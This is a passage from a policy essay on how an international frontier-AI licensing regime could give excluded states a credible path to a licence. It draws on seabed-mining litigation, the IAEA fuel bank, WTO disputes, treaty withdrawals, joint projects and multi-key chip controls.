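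The commission gave NORI until 31 May to answer its questions. On 21 April NORI asked the commission to explain the questions and their legal basis, and the chair replied that the commission was not in session. NORI sued on 5 June. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) reports that the judges ruled unanimously six weeks later, on 18 July. They ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its procedure and questions, and give NORI reasonable time to respond.

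NORI wanted the judges to suspend the inquiry, but they did not. Hong (2026) explains in *Before Exploitation Begins* that the Authority may still decide which contractors to investigate and what to conclude, but the court can check whether it treats them fairly during the investigation. The order is provisional, and the Chamber has not yet ruled on the dispute itself.

The case is encouraging about speed and fair hearings, but it gives less reason for confidence about refusals because no rejected applicant has yet brought a challenge before the Chamber. A court with the same limits could make an AI licensing body explain a refusal and hear the applicant again, but it could not grant the licence if the treaty left admission to the members' discretion. If the treaty instead required the body to license every state that met the criteria, judges could decide whether a refusal was lawful.

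### What developing states lost in 1994

The United States and most other industrial countries refused to ratify the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because they objected to its mining rules (Part XI). In July 1994 the European Commission reported that almost all of the 61 states that had ratified it were developing countries (*Communication from the Commission to the Council*, 1994). The treaty was about to take effect without most of the states that had the money and technology for mining. Governments therefore negotiated the 1994 agreement, which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

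| Subject | Promise in 1982 | After 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members would fund its first mine | No duty to fund any mine, and it must begin through joint ventures |
| Technology | Contractors had to make it available on fair terms | Developing states must first seek it on the open market |
| Competition with mines on land | Limits on seabed production | No limits, but a fund to help badly affected developing countries |
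| Reserved areas | For developing states or the Enterprise | The contributing company gets first refusal on a joint venture, and may apply itself if the Enterprise does not do so in time |
| Review of the system | A conference 15 years after mining began, with power to propose changes by a three-fourths vote | No guaranteed conference, and the Council must recommend any review |

The fund for affected countries can draw only on payments from contractors and voluntary contributions. It therefore depends on an industry that has not begun commercial mining.

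The industrial states didn't break these promises, since most had never ratified the treaty that contained them. Developing states accepted the changes in the hope that nearly every country would join, and most industrial countries did. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but never ratified it. The agreement could take effect without American ratification once 40 states had accepted it, including at least five developed states from a specified group.

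Excluded states negotiating an AI regime may face pressure to make concessions, because the leading states have the chips and the models. The excluded states could make each concession take effect only if the government that asked for it ratifies the agreement. Otherwise, a leading state can weaken the promised path to qualify during the negotiations and still stay outside the regime.

### The American licensing route

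In 1980, the United States passed its own law on seabed mining in international waters. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to speed up permits under it, and The Metals Company soon applied through an American subsidiary. According to Mongabay, the applications cover many of the areas for which the company's other subsidiaries hold contracts with the Authority. It is disputed whether the American law can authorise this mining under international law.

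In January 2026 the responsible agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued a final rule that revised its procedure so companies can apply for exploration and commercial mining together (NOAA, *Deep Seabed Mining*). The agency has since certified one of the company's exploration applications, and conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency had published none of the relevant documents for review.

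The company's main application, which includes commercial mining, was still pending in November. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision by mid-December. The Authority extended NORI's contract by five years on 20 July. The 1994 agreement requires such extensions if a contractor has tried in good faith to prepare for mining but was prevented by circumstances beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not justify mining. The company can therefore keep its place in the international system while it seeks a US permit.

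A state that stays outside a treaty may still have duties under customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice. Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States must still prevent pollution and assess the environmental effects of mining in advance, even though it never accepted a treaty's rules on who may mine. Frontier AI has no comparable long-established custom, so if a leading state left a licensing regime, the adjudicating body would have few rules to apply to it.

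### The nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank shows how a regime can put some of what it promises beyond the suppliers' control. Countries with nuclear power may fear that a supplier will cut off their fuel for political reasons, which gives them an argument for enriching their own uranium with equipment that can also make material for a bomb. The bank is meant to weaken that argument by keeping a stock of fuel that a country can buy if other supplies fail.

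The IAEA describes a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. After processing, the uranium would fuel a typical large reactor for about three years. Donors pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036, according to the IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational*. They included the European Union, the United States, Kuwait, Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private organisation. Because the money came in advance, a donor cannot threaten the bank by withholding next year's contribution.

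A country may buy from the bank if it meets three published conditions. First, exceptional circumstances must have interrupted its fuel supply, leaving it unable to get fuel by any other means. Second, it must have an agreement that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA inspection. Third, the agency must have found no diversion of declared nuclear material there, and its Board of Governors must not be considering any inspection problem concerning the country. The Director General decides whether the country qualifies, without asking the Board to approve each sale. The country pays the market price in advance, which lets the agency replace the stock.

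These conditions are more definite than "trusted partner", but governments could still obstruct a sale. Board members could question the country's inspections. To reach most customers, the fuel would also have to cross Russia or China, or take a harder route.

The IAEA owns the fuel in the bank, but no country is publicly known to have used it since the stock arrived in 2019. The IAEA designed the bank "to be used rarely", according to the Arms Control Association, so the lack of use does not make it a failure. Suppliers may have behaved reliably because the market works, or partly because cutting a country off would achieve less while the bank exists. Some governments may also consider the bank too small to rely on. It is impossible to tell from the lack of use which explanation is right, or whether the Director General would release fuel if a major power objected.

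An AI regime could hold a reserve of chips in the same way. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $150 million would buy 4,800 of them, not counting buildings or electricity. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take these chips about eight months, and one the size of Grok 4's would take more than three years. The reserve could support a first licensed run but could not replace a normal supply. Between emergencies, the regime could lend the chips to researchers, which would also test whether releases worked.

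### An appeal court without judges

The WTO used to have one of the strongest international courts. A panel hears each trade dispute, and its ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Before the ruling takes effect, either side may appeal to the Appellate Body, which normally has seven judges and needs three for each case.

Every World Trade Organization member must agree to the appointment of appeals judges. JURIST's *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court* (2019) reported that the United States blocked new judges and second terms for more than two years, until fewer than three judges remained in December 2019. The United States complained that the judges exceeded their powers, missed their 90-day deadline and finished cases after their terms had ended. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. On 23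 June 2026 the United States blocked a request from 130 members to fill the vacancies, for the 98th time according to *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026).

A government that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can now block the ruling by appealing, because the appeals court has no judges. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes a recent case in which a panel ruled against American tax credits that favoured domestic products, on 30 January 2026, and the United States appealed. The European Union, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but that agreement does not bind the United States.

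Some of the American complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body had substance, especially those about deadlines. But the rules let one member disable the court without persuading anyone else that the complaints were justified. An AI treaty could let judges stay until their successors arrive, and have an outside official fill any seat that has been empty for 90 days. The treaty should expressly authorize judges to stay, since the United States objected that the Appellate Body's judges had given themselves that permission. If a tribunal still could not hear an appeal, the technical commission's recommendation should take effect.

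### The security exception

Even a working court may be unable to review a decision that a government calls a matter of national security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations, and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. The United States argues that each state alone decides whether the exception applies.

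WTO panels have rejected that view. In 2019 a panel reviewing Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory ruled that panels can decide for themselves whether an emergency exists. A state may largely define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its action must have at least a plausible connection to them. The panel found that Russia met this test and ruled in its favor.

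In 2020 another panel applied the same approach to an identically worded exception in the intellectual property rules. It accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar could justify measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it saw no plausible security reason for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company that was pirating the broadcaster's programmes.

In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium and against a requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. They found that international tensions over these matters were not serious enough to count as an emergency. The United States said it would not let the WTO judge its national security, and appealed both rulings to the Appellate Body, which had no members.

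The panels developed a test that leaves states considerable freedom but excludes some pretexts. Nobody has shown that a leading state will accept an unfavourable result. Chips would be a harder case than steel, because armies use AI and a supplier could often plausibly claim a military connection.

### A model procedure for an AI licence

The following procedure is based on these cases, but no government has proposed it. States would accept the tribunal's jurisdiction when they joined the regime and could not withdraw that consent while an application was pending.

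| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | If they do not act in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the application is complete | Secretariat | 30 | It counts as complete |
| Inspect and publish the findings | Inspectors and accredited testers | 120 | A reserve team gets 60 days |
| Correct errors and answer objections | Applicant | 30 | The findings stand |
| Apply the criteria and recommend a decision | Technical commission | 60 | A reserve panel gets 60 days |
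| Admit or refuse | Council of member states | 60 | A recommended licence takes effect |
| File an appeal | Applicant or objecting state | 30 | The decision becomes final |
| Decide the appeal | Tribunal | 120 | The commission's recommendation takes effect |

The applicant would have to prove that it meets each criterion. The commission would decide by majority and give reasons for every finding. If it found that the applicant did not meet a criterion, it would identify the defect and set a date for another test. If assessors disagreed about a safety case, the commission would recommend the largest training run that most of them considered acceptably safe.

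The Council could reject a recommended licence only by a two-thirds vote that included most of the unlicensed states, and it would have to name the criterion the applicant had failed. If the reserve panel missed its deadline too, the applicant would get a provisional licence, at a tenth of the full limit, provided that inspectors had confirmed every criterion they could measure. This default would prevent governments from blocking an applicant through delay, without letting an uninspected state train at the frontier.

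A state with a security objection would have to file it before the inspectors finished, and would bear the burden of proof. It could show secret evidence to three reviewers with security clearance, chosen from a list that members had approved before the application. The applicant would receive a summary of that evidence detailed enough to answer, and a lawyer with clearance would argue on its behalf. Britain and Canada use similar lawyers in some security cases, but these lawyers usually can't discuss the secret material with the people they represent, so the summary is important. The reviewers would disregard any evidence that the objecting state refused to show them.

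The UN's sanctions list for Al-Qaida and Islamic State is a precedent for combining secret evidence with a default that favours the weaker side. An ombudsperson reviews requests for removal from people on the list. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep it or the Security Council decides otherwise. The ombudsperson still depends on governments to share their intelligence.

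Without reserve teams, an applicant would wait 300 days for a decision and up to 450 with an appeal. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be nearly four times as large after 300 days and about seven times as large after 450. The licence should set the applicant's limit as a share of what the leading states are allowed to train, because a fixed number of operations could be out of date before the tribunal ruled.

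### When a leading state refuses to sell the chips

Suppose Velmora completes the procedure, receives a full licence and plans a training run the size of Grok 4's. It has 20,000 H100s and needs about 64,000, so it orders 44,000 more for roughly $1.4 billion. The supplier's government did not object to Velmora's application, but it now refuses an export licence, saying new intelligence shows that Velmora's army would use the chips.

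Velmora's licence remains valid, but the tribunal can help only if the treaty also created a duty to supply. Velmora would probably have no case under Trager and colleagues' scheme, but a better chance under Belfield's chip agreement. It could also complain to the WTO, whose rules generally forbid export restrictions. The supplier's government would invoke the security exception and, if it lost, could leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members.

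A better treaty would require members to approve chip sales to licensed states unless they proved a security objection under the rules for secret evidence. The objecting government would have to explain why its evidence was new, since it had missed its chance to object earlier. If the reviewers found the evidence convincing, the sale would stop and Velmora might lose its licence. Otherwise, the tribunal would order the government to approve the sale.

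The supplier's government could still refuse, and a small country has little power to retaliate, even when a court allows it. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling in 2005 and later received permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Many years later, the two countries still had not settled. A reserve of 4,800 chips would cover about a ninth of Velmora's order. Velmora might rent the rest in a third country, unless the supplier's government controlled those chips too.

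### Who should judge security

Governments have good reasons to keep security judgements for themselves. They have intelligence that they cannot safely share with an international panel, and their citizens, not the adjudicators, would suffer if the panel mistakenly licensed a state that then used a model in an attack. Overruling a major power is also dangerous in practice, as the United States has shown at the WTO. A regime that allows some unfair refusals may last longer than one that forbids them all and loses its most important member.

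Almost any objection to a competitor in frontier AI can be presented as a security objection. If the leading states made the final decision on all such objections, getting a licence would still depend on their permission.

A government will almost certainly keep the final decision on whether dangerous goods leave its territory, whatever a treaty provides, but it has a weaker claim to decide whether another state may train a model on chips that state already owns. The tribunal should therefore have the last word on the licence. Any member could still demand an emergency suspension of, say, 30 days if it immediately presented evidence to the reviewers. A supplier that refused chips against the tribunal's ruling would have no right to stop other members from selling them, though this would help Velmora only if another supplier could make chips good enough for the training run.

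## Whether leading states can bind themselves

A leading state that dislikes a tribunal's ruling can withhold chips or even leave the regime. A sceptic might conclude that no promise of a licence is credible, because a leading state can leave any treaty, nobody can force it to stay, and the stakes in frontier AI are high enough that it will leave once keeping the promise harms its interests.

### How easily a state can leave

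Treaty law makes leaving harder than the sceptic assumes. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* applies to AI, a state may withdraw from a treaty if the text allows it or every other party consents. If the text has no exit clause, a state may not leave unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies that they did. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke suggests one likely example in AI would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

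Negotiators could make withdrawal harder by leaving out an exit clause, as the drafters of the UN Charter did, but a determined government might leave anyway. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. The UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

The United States has left three important agreements under very different exit rules.

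| Agreement | Rule on leaving | American exit |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests | Notice in December 2001, out in June 2002 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | No notice during the first three years, then one year's notice | Announced in June 2017, out in November 2020, back in February 2021, out again in January 2026 |
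| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | None, because the deal was a political commitment and not a treaty | Announced on 8 May 2018, with all sanctions back within 180 days |

The United States faced few consequences for leaving the ABM Treaty. Russia called the decision a mistake and said it was no longer bound by the START II arms treaty, which had never taken effect. Thirty-two members of Congress sued President Bush for acting without their consent, and a federal court dismissed the case.

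The Paris rule worked better at least once, when it delayed the first American exit until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. The winner rejoined within weeks of taking office. The three-year lock had expired by the second exit, so President Trump needed to give only a year's notice, which ran out early in the same term. A licensing regime could require four years' notice at any point, so that an American president who wanted to leave would have to win another election or persuade a successor to go through with it.

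Iran fared worse. It had no treaty claim against the United States, and the other powers could not supply what Washington took away. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project in Iran because it feared American sanctions, although the European Union had forbidden its companies to comply with them. Similarly, a licence that four leading states respected could be useless to a late entrant if the fifth controlled the chips.

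A notice period only delays a state's exit from a treaty. Some investment treaties also have a survival clause, which keeps certain duties in force after a state has left. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for twenty years after a state withdraws. Italy's withdrawal took effect in January 2016. A British oil company sued Italy the next year over a refused drilling permit, and arbitrators awarded the company about €190 million in 2022. Another panel annulled the award in 2025, but Italy's withdrawal had not prevented the case. An AI treaty could similarly require a departing state to keep supplying every country that had already qualified or applied.

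Governments leave treaties less often than these cases suggest. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the law professor Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. However, most treaties require little of their members, so the count is weak evidence of how often states would leave one that required them to supply a competitor with frontier AI.

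### Why some rulers have kept costly promises

No outside power forced the English crown to repay its debts, but after 1688 it mostly did. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast explain why. The Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to his bankers. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and could examine spending, and the king soon lost the power to dismiss judges. Parliament had also removed two kings in forty years, so the next king had reason to take it seriously. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Lenders who had demanded 14 per cent on long-term loans in the early 1690s accepted about 3 per cent by the 1730s.

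Later scholars have qualified this account. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for decades after the reforms. David Stasavage argued that the crown's credit depended on which party controlled Parliament, because the Whigs had more lenders among their supporters than the Tories did.

Stasavage's point matters most for an excluded state. The lenders could rely on the government's promise because they had votes inside that government, whereas Brazil has no votes in the US Congress. Its nearest substitute would be an American industry that profits from its admission. Chip companies are the obvious candidate because each new licence would bring them a customer, and their complaints helped to end the Diffusion Rule. However, the leading AI developers also lobby, and they would have the opposite interest.

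*After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, examines why a dominant state would accept limits on its power, a practice he calls strategic restraint. A state that has just won a major war knows that its advantage will fade. It can use the advantage to take what it wants immediately, or it can build institutions that limit its own freedom. Those limits persuade weaker states to accept an order that will still favour the winner after its power declines. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to Western Europe through NATO and economic institutions. He thinks democracies can bind themselves most credibly, because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

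Randall Schweller, a critic of the theory, replied in 2001 that these institutions rarely stopped the United States from doing what it wanted, and that its allies cooperated because they feared the Soviet Union. Recent events partly support both Schweller and Ikenberry. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, which suggests that institutions bind states less than Ikenberry hoped. But the United States has stayed in NATO despite years of presidential complaints.

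Ikenberry's argument depends on the leading state expecting to decline. A government that expects AI to give it a permanent advantage has little reason to restrain itself now to earn goodwill for a time when it is weaker. The case for strategic restraint is therefore much stronger while the leading states still fear being overtaken than after one of them has secured a lasting lead.

### How high the stakes are

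*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI and establish unilateral control over its development worldwide. To succeed, it would have to turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over every other country. A government with that plan would break a promise to give other states access, whatever the penalty. Barnett and Scher consider the plan unacceptably dangerous and list mechanisms for credible benefit sharing among the questions that still need research.

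The sceptic is probably right about such a government, but the stakes depend on the applicant as well as the leader. Licensing Norway to train a model a hundredth the size of the largest American one would hardly threaten the United States, but licensing Russia might. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Leading states will thus be most reluctant to license the countries whose restraint is most valuable. For lesser competitors, a moderate penalty for refusing a licence could be enough, and several devices could impose such a penalty.

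### A law at home

A leading state could write the promise into domestic law, requiring its officials to approve chip exports to any country the regime had licensed. Refused applicants and the companies that wanted to supply them could sue. To break the promise, the government would have to pass a new statute or openly defy its own courts.

In December 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without either the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested the law in court, and some lawyers doubt that Congress can limit the president in this way.

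The TikTok case shows how such a law could fail. In 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese owner to sell its American business or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in January 2025. President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and kept renewing that instruction for a year, until a sale went through. A president could neglect a duty to approve chip exports just as easily, although an exporter with a cancelled order would have a reason to sue. In China, where courts answer to the Communist Party, a domestic law would add little to the government's promise.

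### Equal treatment

Under an equal-treatment clause, a country that accepts strict terms can claim any better terms that the leading state later gives another country. This discourages the leading state from rewarding a favourite, because it may have to extend each concession to every country with the clause.

In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, two processes that can produce material for a bomb. In return, the United States agreed that the terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other state without nuclear weapons in the Middle East. If one of those states gets a better deal, the UAE may request the details and then request consultations about amending its own agreement.

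Saudi Arabia has long refused to renounce uranium enrichment, and in November 2025 it and the United States announced that they had completed negotiations on their own nuclear agreement. If that agreement lets the Saudis enrich, the UAE could claim similar terms. It would not get them automatically, because the clause in its agreement provides for talks and Washington could refuse to change anything. An AI treaty should instead give the better terms to every state that holds such a clause from the day the favoured state receives them.

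Even then, an excluded state would gain nothing until the leading states admitted another state. The UAE clause covers only the treatment of other states that lack nuclear weapons, so the UAE cannot use it to claim what the nuclear powers allow themselves. Such a clause can also discourage admission. If licensing Norway meant licensing twelve others on the same terms, the leading states might prefer to refuse Norway.

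### Capacity set aside in advance

Developing countries once feared that all the good positions for geostationary satellites would be taken before they could afford to launch one. Each of these satellites stays above one point on the equator, and those that use the same frequencies from nearby positions interfere with each other. The usual rule favoured whoever filed first. In 1988 the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies, adopted a plan that gave every member at least one orbital position and the frequencies to cover its territory. A country keeps its allotment even if it never launches a satellite.

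Strong space powers have a practical reason to respect the plan. A government that ignored other countries' allotments would invite interference with its own satellites, and it could hardly ask the ITU to protect them.

The allotments have been less valuable in practice than in principle, and many countries have never used theirs. A similar plan reserved positions for broadcasting satellites, but newer systems severely weakened the protection of some of them. In 2019 governments responded by giving the affected countries, many of them African, priority in claiming better positions.

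Radio interference helps enforce ITU allocations, but a leading state that took back reserved computing capacity would face no such consequence. The reserved capacity would also lose value quickly. Suppose a regime set aside 64,000 H100s for Velmora, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in three months. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, that run would be less than 1 per cent of the size of a frontier run after three years. A share of each new generation of chips would hold its value better, as long as suppliers delivered the chips to Velmora's own territory, because a leading state could still withhold chips stored on its own.

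### Shares in a joint project

An excluded state could also buy part of someone else's frontier project. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models together, in a partnership of governments and companies at highly secure sites. The partners would begin with a pilot, raise investment gradually, bring in the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He projected in 2024 that a training run in 2030 might use 2×10²⁹ FLOP, five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, after a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

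A small share of such a project could be worth more than a licence to train alone. If a member with a 5 per cent share could direct 5 per cent of the computation, it would have 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times what xAI used for Grok 4. Few excluded states could afford that much computation by themselves.

Goldstein and Salib, writing for Lawfare, want the United States and China to jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, because the loser of an AI race could face annihilation in a war. Their plan would reduce the danger between the two strongest powers. But other states would face one project instead of two, with no competitor to turn to, unless the owners sold them shares.

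Iran's investment in Eurodif shows that a host state can withhold a plant's output from a foreign shareholder. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion towards this French-led uranium enrichment plant and took an indirect stake of 10 per cent, which was supposed to bring it a tenth of the output. Iran's revolutionary government cancelled its nuclear plans in 1979 and stopped paying. When it later wanted the fuel, France refused to deliver it. Both sides had broken commitments, but France could withhold the fuel because the plant was on its territory. The two governments argued over the loan until 1991, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant.

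Urenco, another enrichment company, has avoided this problem since Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created it by treaty in 1970. Each country has a plant on its own soil, so none can shut the others out by closing its border. A joint AI project could spread its data centres in the same way and keep a copy of each model's weights in several member states. A host that expelled its partners would then lose access to their sites, and the partners would still have the models. This arrangement would weaken security, since every additional copy gives thieves another target.

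### Suppliers in other countries

American developers depend on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory. The three supplier governments could agree to slow deliveries to any leading state that refused a qualified applicant. This would penalize refusal without a court case.

China showed in 2025 that a supplier can change American export policy quickly. On 9 October it announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. Three weeks later the two governments agreed on a truce in which China suspended the new controls for a year and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries.

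The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would find this much harder. Taiwan relies on the United States for protection against China, and ASML's most advanced machines contain a light source made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate by stopping its own exports. Washington is also paying to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers, and TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. Supplier governments would probably not take such risks for Velmora, but they might for themselves, since the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also be excluded states that want licences. The best time to use this leverage is during negotiations over the regime, before the leading states have built replacements.

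### Excluded states acting together

Each excluded state could promise the others that it would resume frontier training, or stop admitting inspectors, if the leading states rejected any applicant that met the criteria. The Vienna Convention lets parties suspend a treaty in some cases of serious breach. A clause that specifically covered such rejections would spare them an argument about whether a single rejection was serious enough.

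Whether the leading states would refuse Velmora depends on how many excluded states would leave in response. Suppose refusing is worth 10 to the leading states, and they lose 3 for each state that leaves. They would still refuse if Velmora and two friendly states left, since they would lose only 9, but not if four states left, since they would lose 12.

Trade disputes show that a state's size affects whether it can enforce a ruling. Antigua won its gambling case against the United States but could do little to enforce the decision. When the WTO ruled against American steel tariffs in 2003, the European Union was ready to impose duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, including products from politically important US states. President Bush lifted the tariffs that December.

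Governments often fail to stay united in such campaigns, though. In early 2017 the African Union endorsed a strategy for collective withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, which many African governments accused of singling out Africans. Nigeria and Senegal objected, Gambia and South Africa dropped their plans to leave, and only Burundi left that year. Leading states could break up a similar group by licensing its strongest member early. An equal-treatment clause would make this less attractive, because the other members could claim the same terms.

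The threat is also dangerous to carry out. States that resumed frontier training in a hurry, without inspectors, would create the risks the regime was meant to prevent. States could begin with a milder step, such as refusing the next reduction in the compute threshold.

### Chips that need several keys

All the devices so far depend on governments acting after someone breaks a promise. Engineers have proposed building some of the enforcement into the chips.

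In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design in which a small processor beside each AI chip would check every job against agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and allow only jobs that complied. The processor and chip would sit in a sealed enclosure that disabled the chip if someone tampered with it. Outsiders could confirm that a data centre had followed the rules without seeing its models or data. The rules would be software, so the parties could change them, but each chip would accept a change only with the right digital signatures.

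A threshold scheme divides the authority to issue those signatures among several keyholders, so that no single government controls it and any sufficiently large group can sign. Suppose the nine keyholders are three leading states, three late entrants and three other countries, and a large training run needs approval from any five. The leading states could not block a run that the other six supported, and the late entrants would need the support of at least two other keyholders to approve one.

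Most of this work concerns limits on AI development. In one version, described by Finke, signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. Securing access is harder, because a lock can disable a chip but cannot force a supplier to deliver one. The leading states would therefore have to ship the chips before the receiving state qualified. Velmora could receive its 64,000 H100s, worth about $2 billion at 2025 prices, while it was still preparing its application, and the supplier could no longer cancel the shipment. Velmora could immediately use the chips to run models and train small ones. Once it qualified, five keyholders could unlock them for frontier training.

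The chips would need fresh signatures from at least five keyholders at regular intervals. If they instead unlocked automatically on a fixed date unless the keyholders objected, Velmora could disconnect the chips from the network so that no objection arrived. Because at least five keyholders must stay willing to sign, the late entrants should choose some of the neutral keyholders.

Keys could also give excluded states leverage over leading ones. If American and Chinese data centres needed regular signatures from the same nine keyholders, a state that defied the tribunal could lose the use of its own chips. This would be far stronger than any treaty penalty, so a leading state would be unlikely to accept it. Any that did would be tempted to keep a secret stock of chips that work without signatures.

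The technology is immature. No AI chip on the market in 2025 fully implemented the design described in that year's work, and experts still disagree about whether rival states could ever trust such hardware. Finke hopes that governments will build it but plans as if they will not have it. A chip's manufacturer could hide a switch in it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in chips made for the Chinese market, and the company denied that there were any. Velmora would have the same worry about its supplier, and the supplier would worry that Velmora's engineers might open the enclosures and free all 64,000 chips at once.

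For the next few years, a regime could more realistically combine early delivery with ordinary inspection. Inspectors could disconnect the fast links between groups of chips, seal the sockets, and remove the seals when the tribunal approved. A late entrant could break the seals, but inspectors would find out. A leading state could not prevent approval by staying away.

### What the leading states were offering in late 2026

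On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their frontier models, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire independent auditors and put a board committee in charge of the results. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it acknowledges that laws may follow. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation.

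The accord gives excluded states no rights, and a later administration could drop it without repealing anything. Its external audits could still help those states indirectly. Once American companies accept independent auditors, their government will find it harder to argue that the same checks are too intrusive for incumbents in an international regime.

Trump's remarks in November suggest that a binding treaty is unlikely. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). Since he objects to strong rules for American companies, he is unlikely to accept foreign judges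 who could order chip exports.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democracies then coordinate limits on the speed of AI progress, and that they also try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes principles for American legislation based on this plan and calls for talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

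Evaluators of this kind could do much of the inspection that a licensing regime needs. However, the plan has no procedure for admitting new states, and Amodei recommends pacing partly because it need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". A democracy without a frontier developer might hope for better treatment than an authoritarian state, but this would depend on whether others judged it friendly. In December, Amodei doubted that a temporary halt agreed among the major powers could last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. He preferred a mix of measures that included national regulation and chip controls.

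OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Although they did not discuss excluded states, their proposal would help late entrants more than anything else on offer, because a ceiling on capability would bind the most advanced developers first. Those behind could keep improving until they reached the same ceiling, provided they could get chips.

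At a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Later that month the two presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

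These talks could produce the cooperation that any licensing regime needs, since either country could wreck such a regime alone. No other state takes part in them. If they lead to a treaty, the two governments may settle its main terms in private and then present them to everyone else, as Washington and Moscow did in 1967 with their identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. No proposal or agreement so far gives an excluded state a path to a licence.

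### After an election, and after a shift in power

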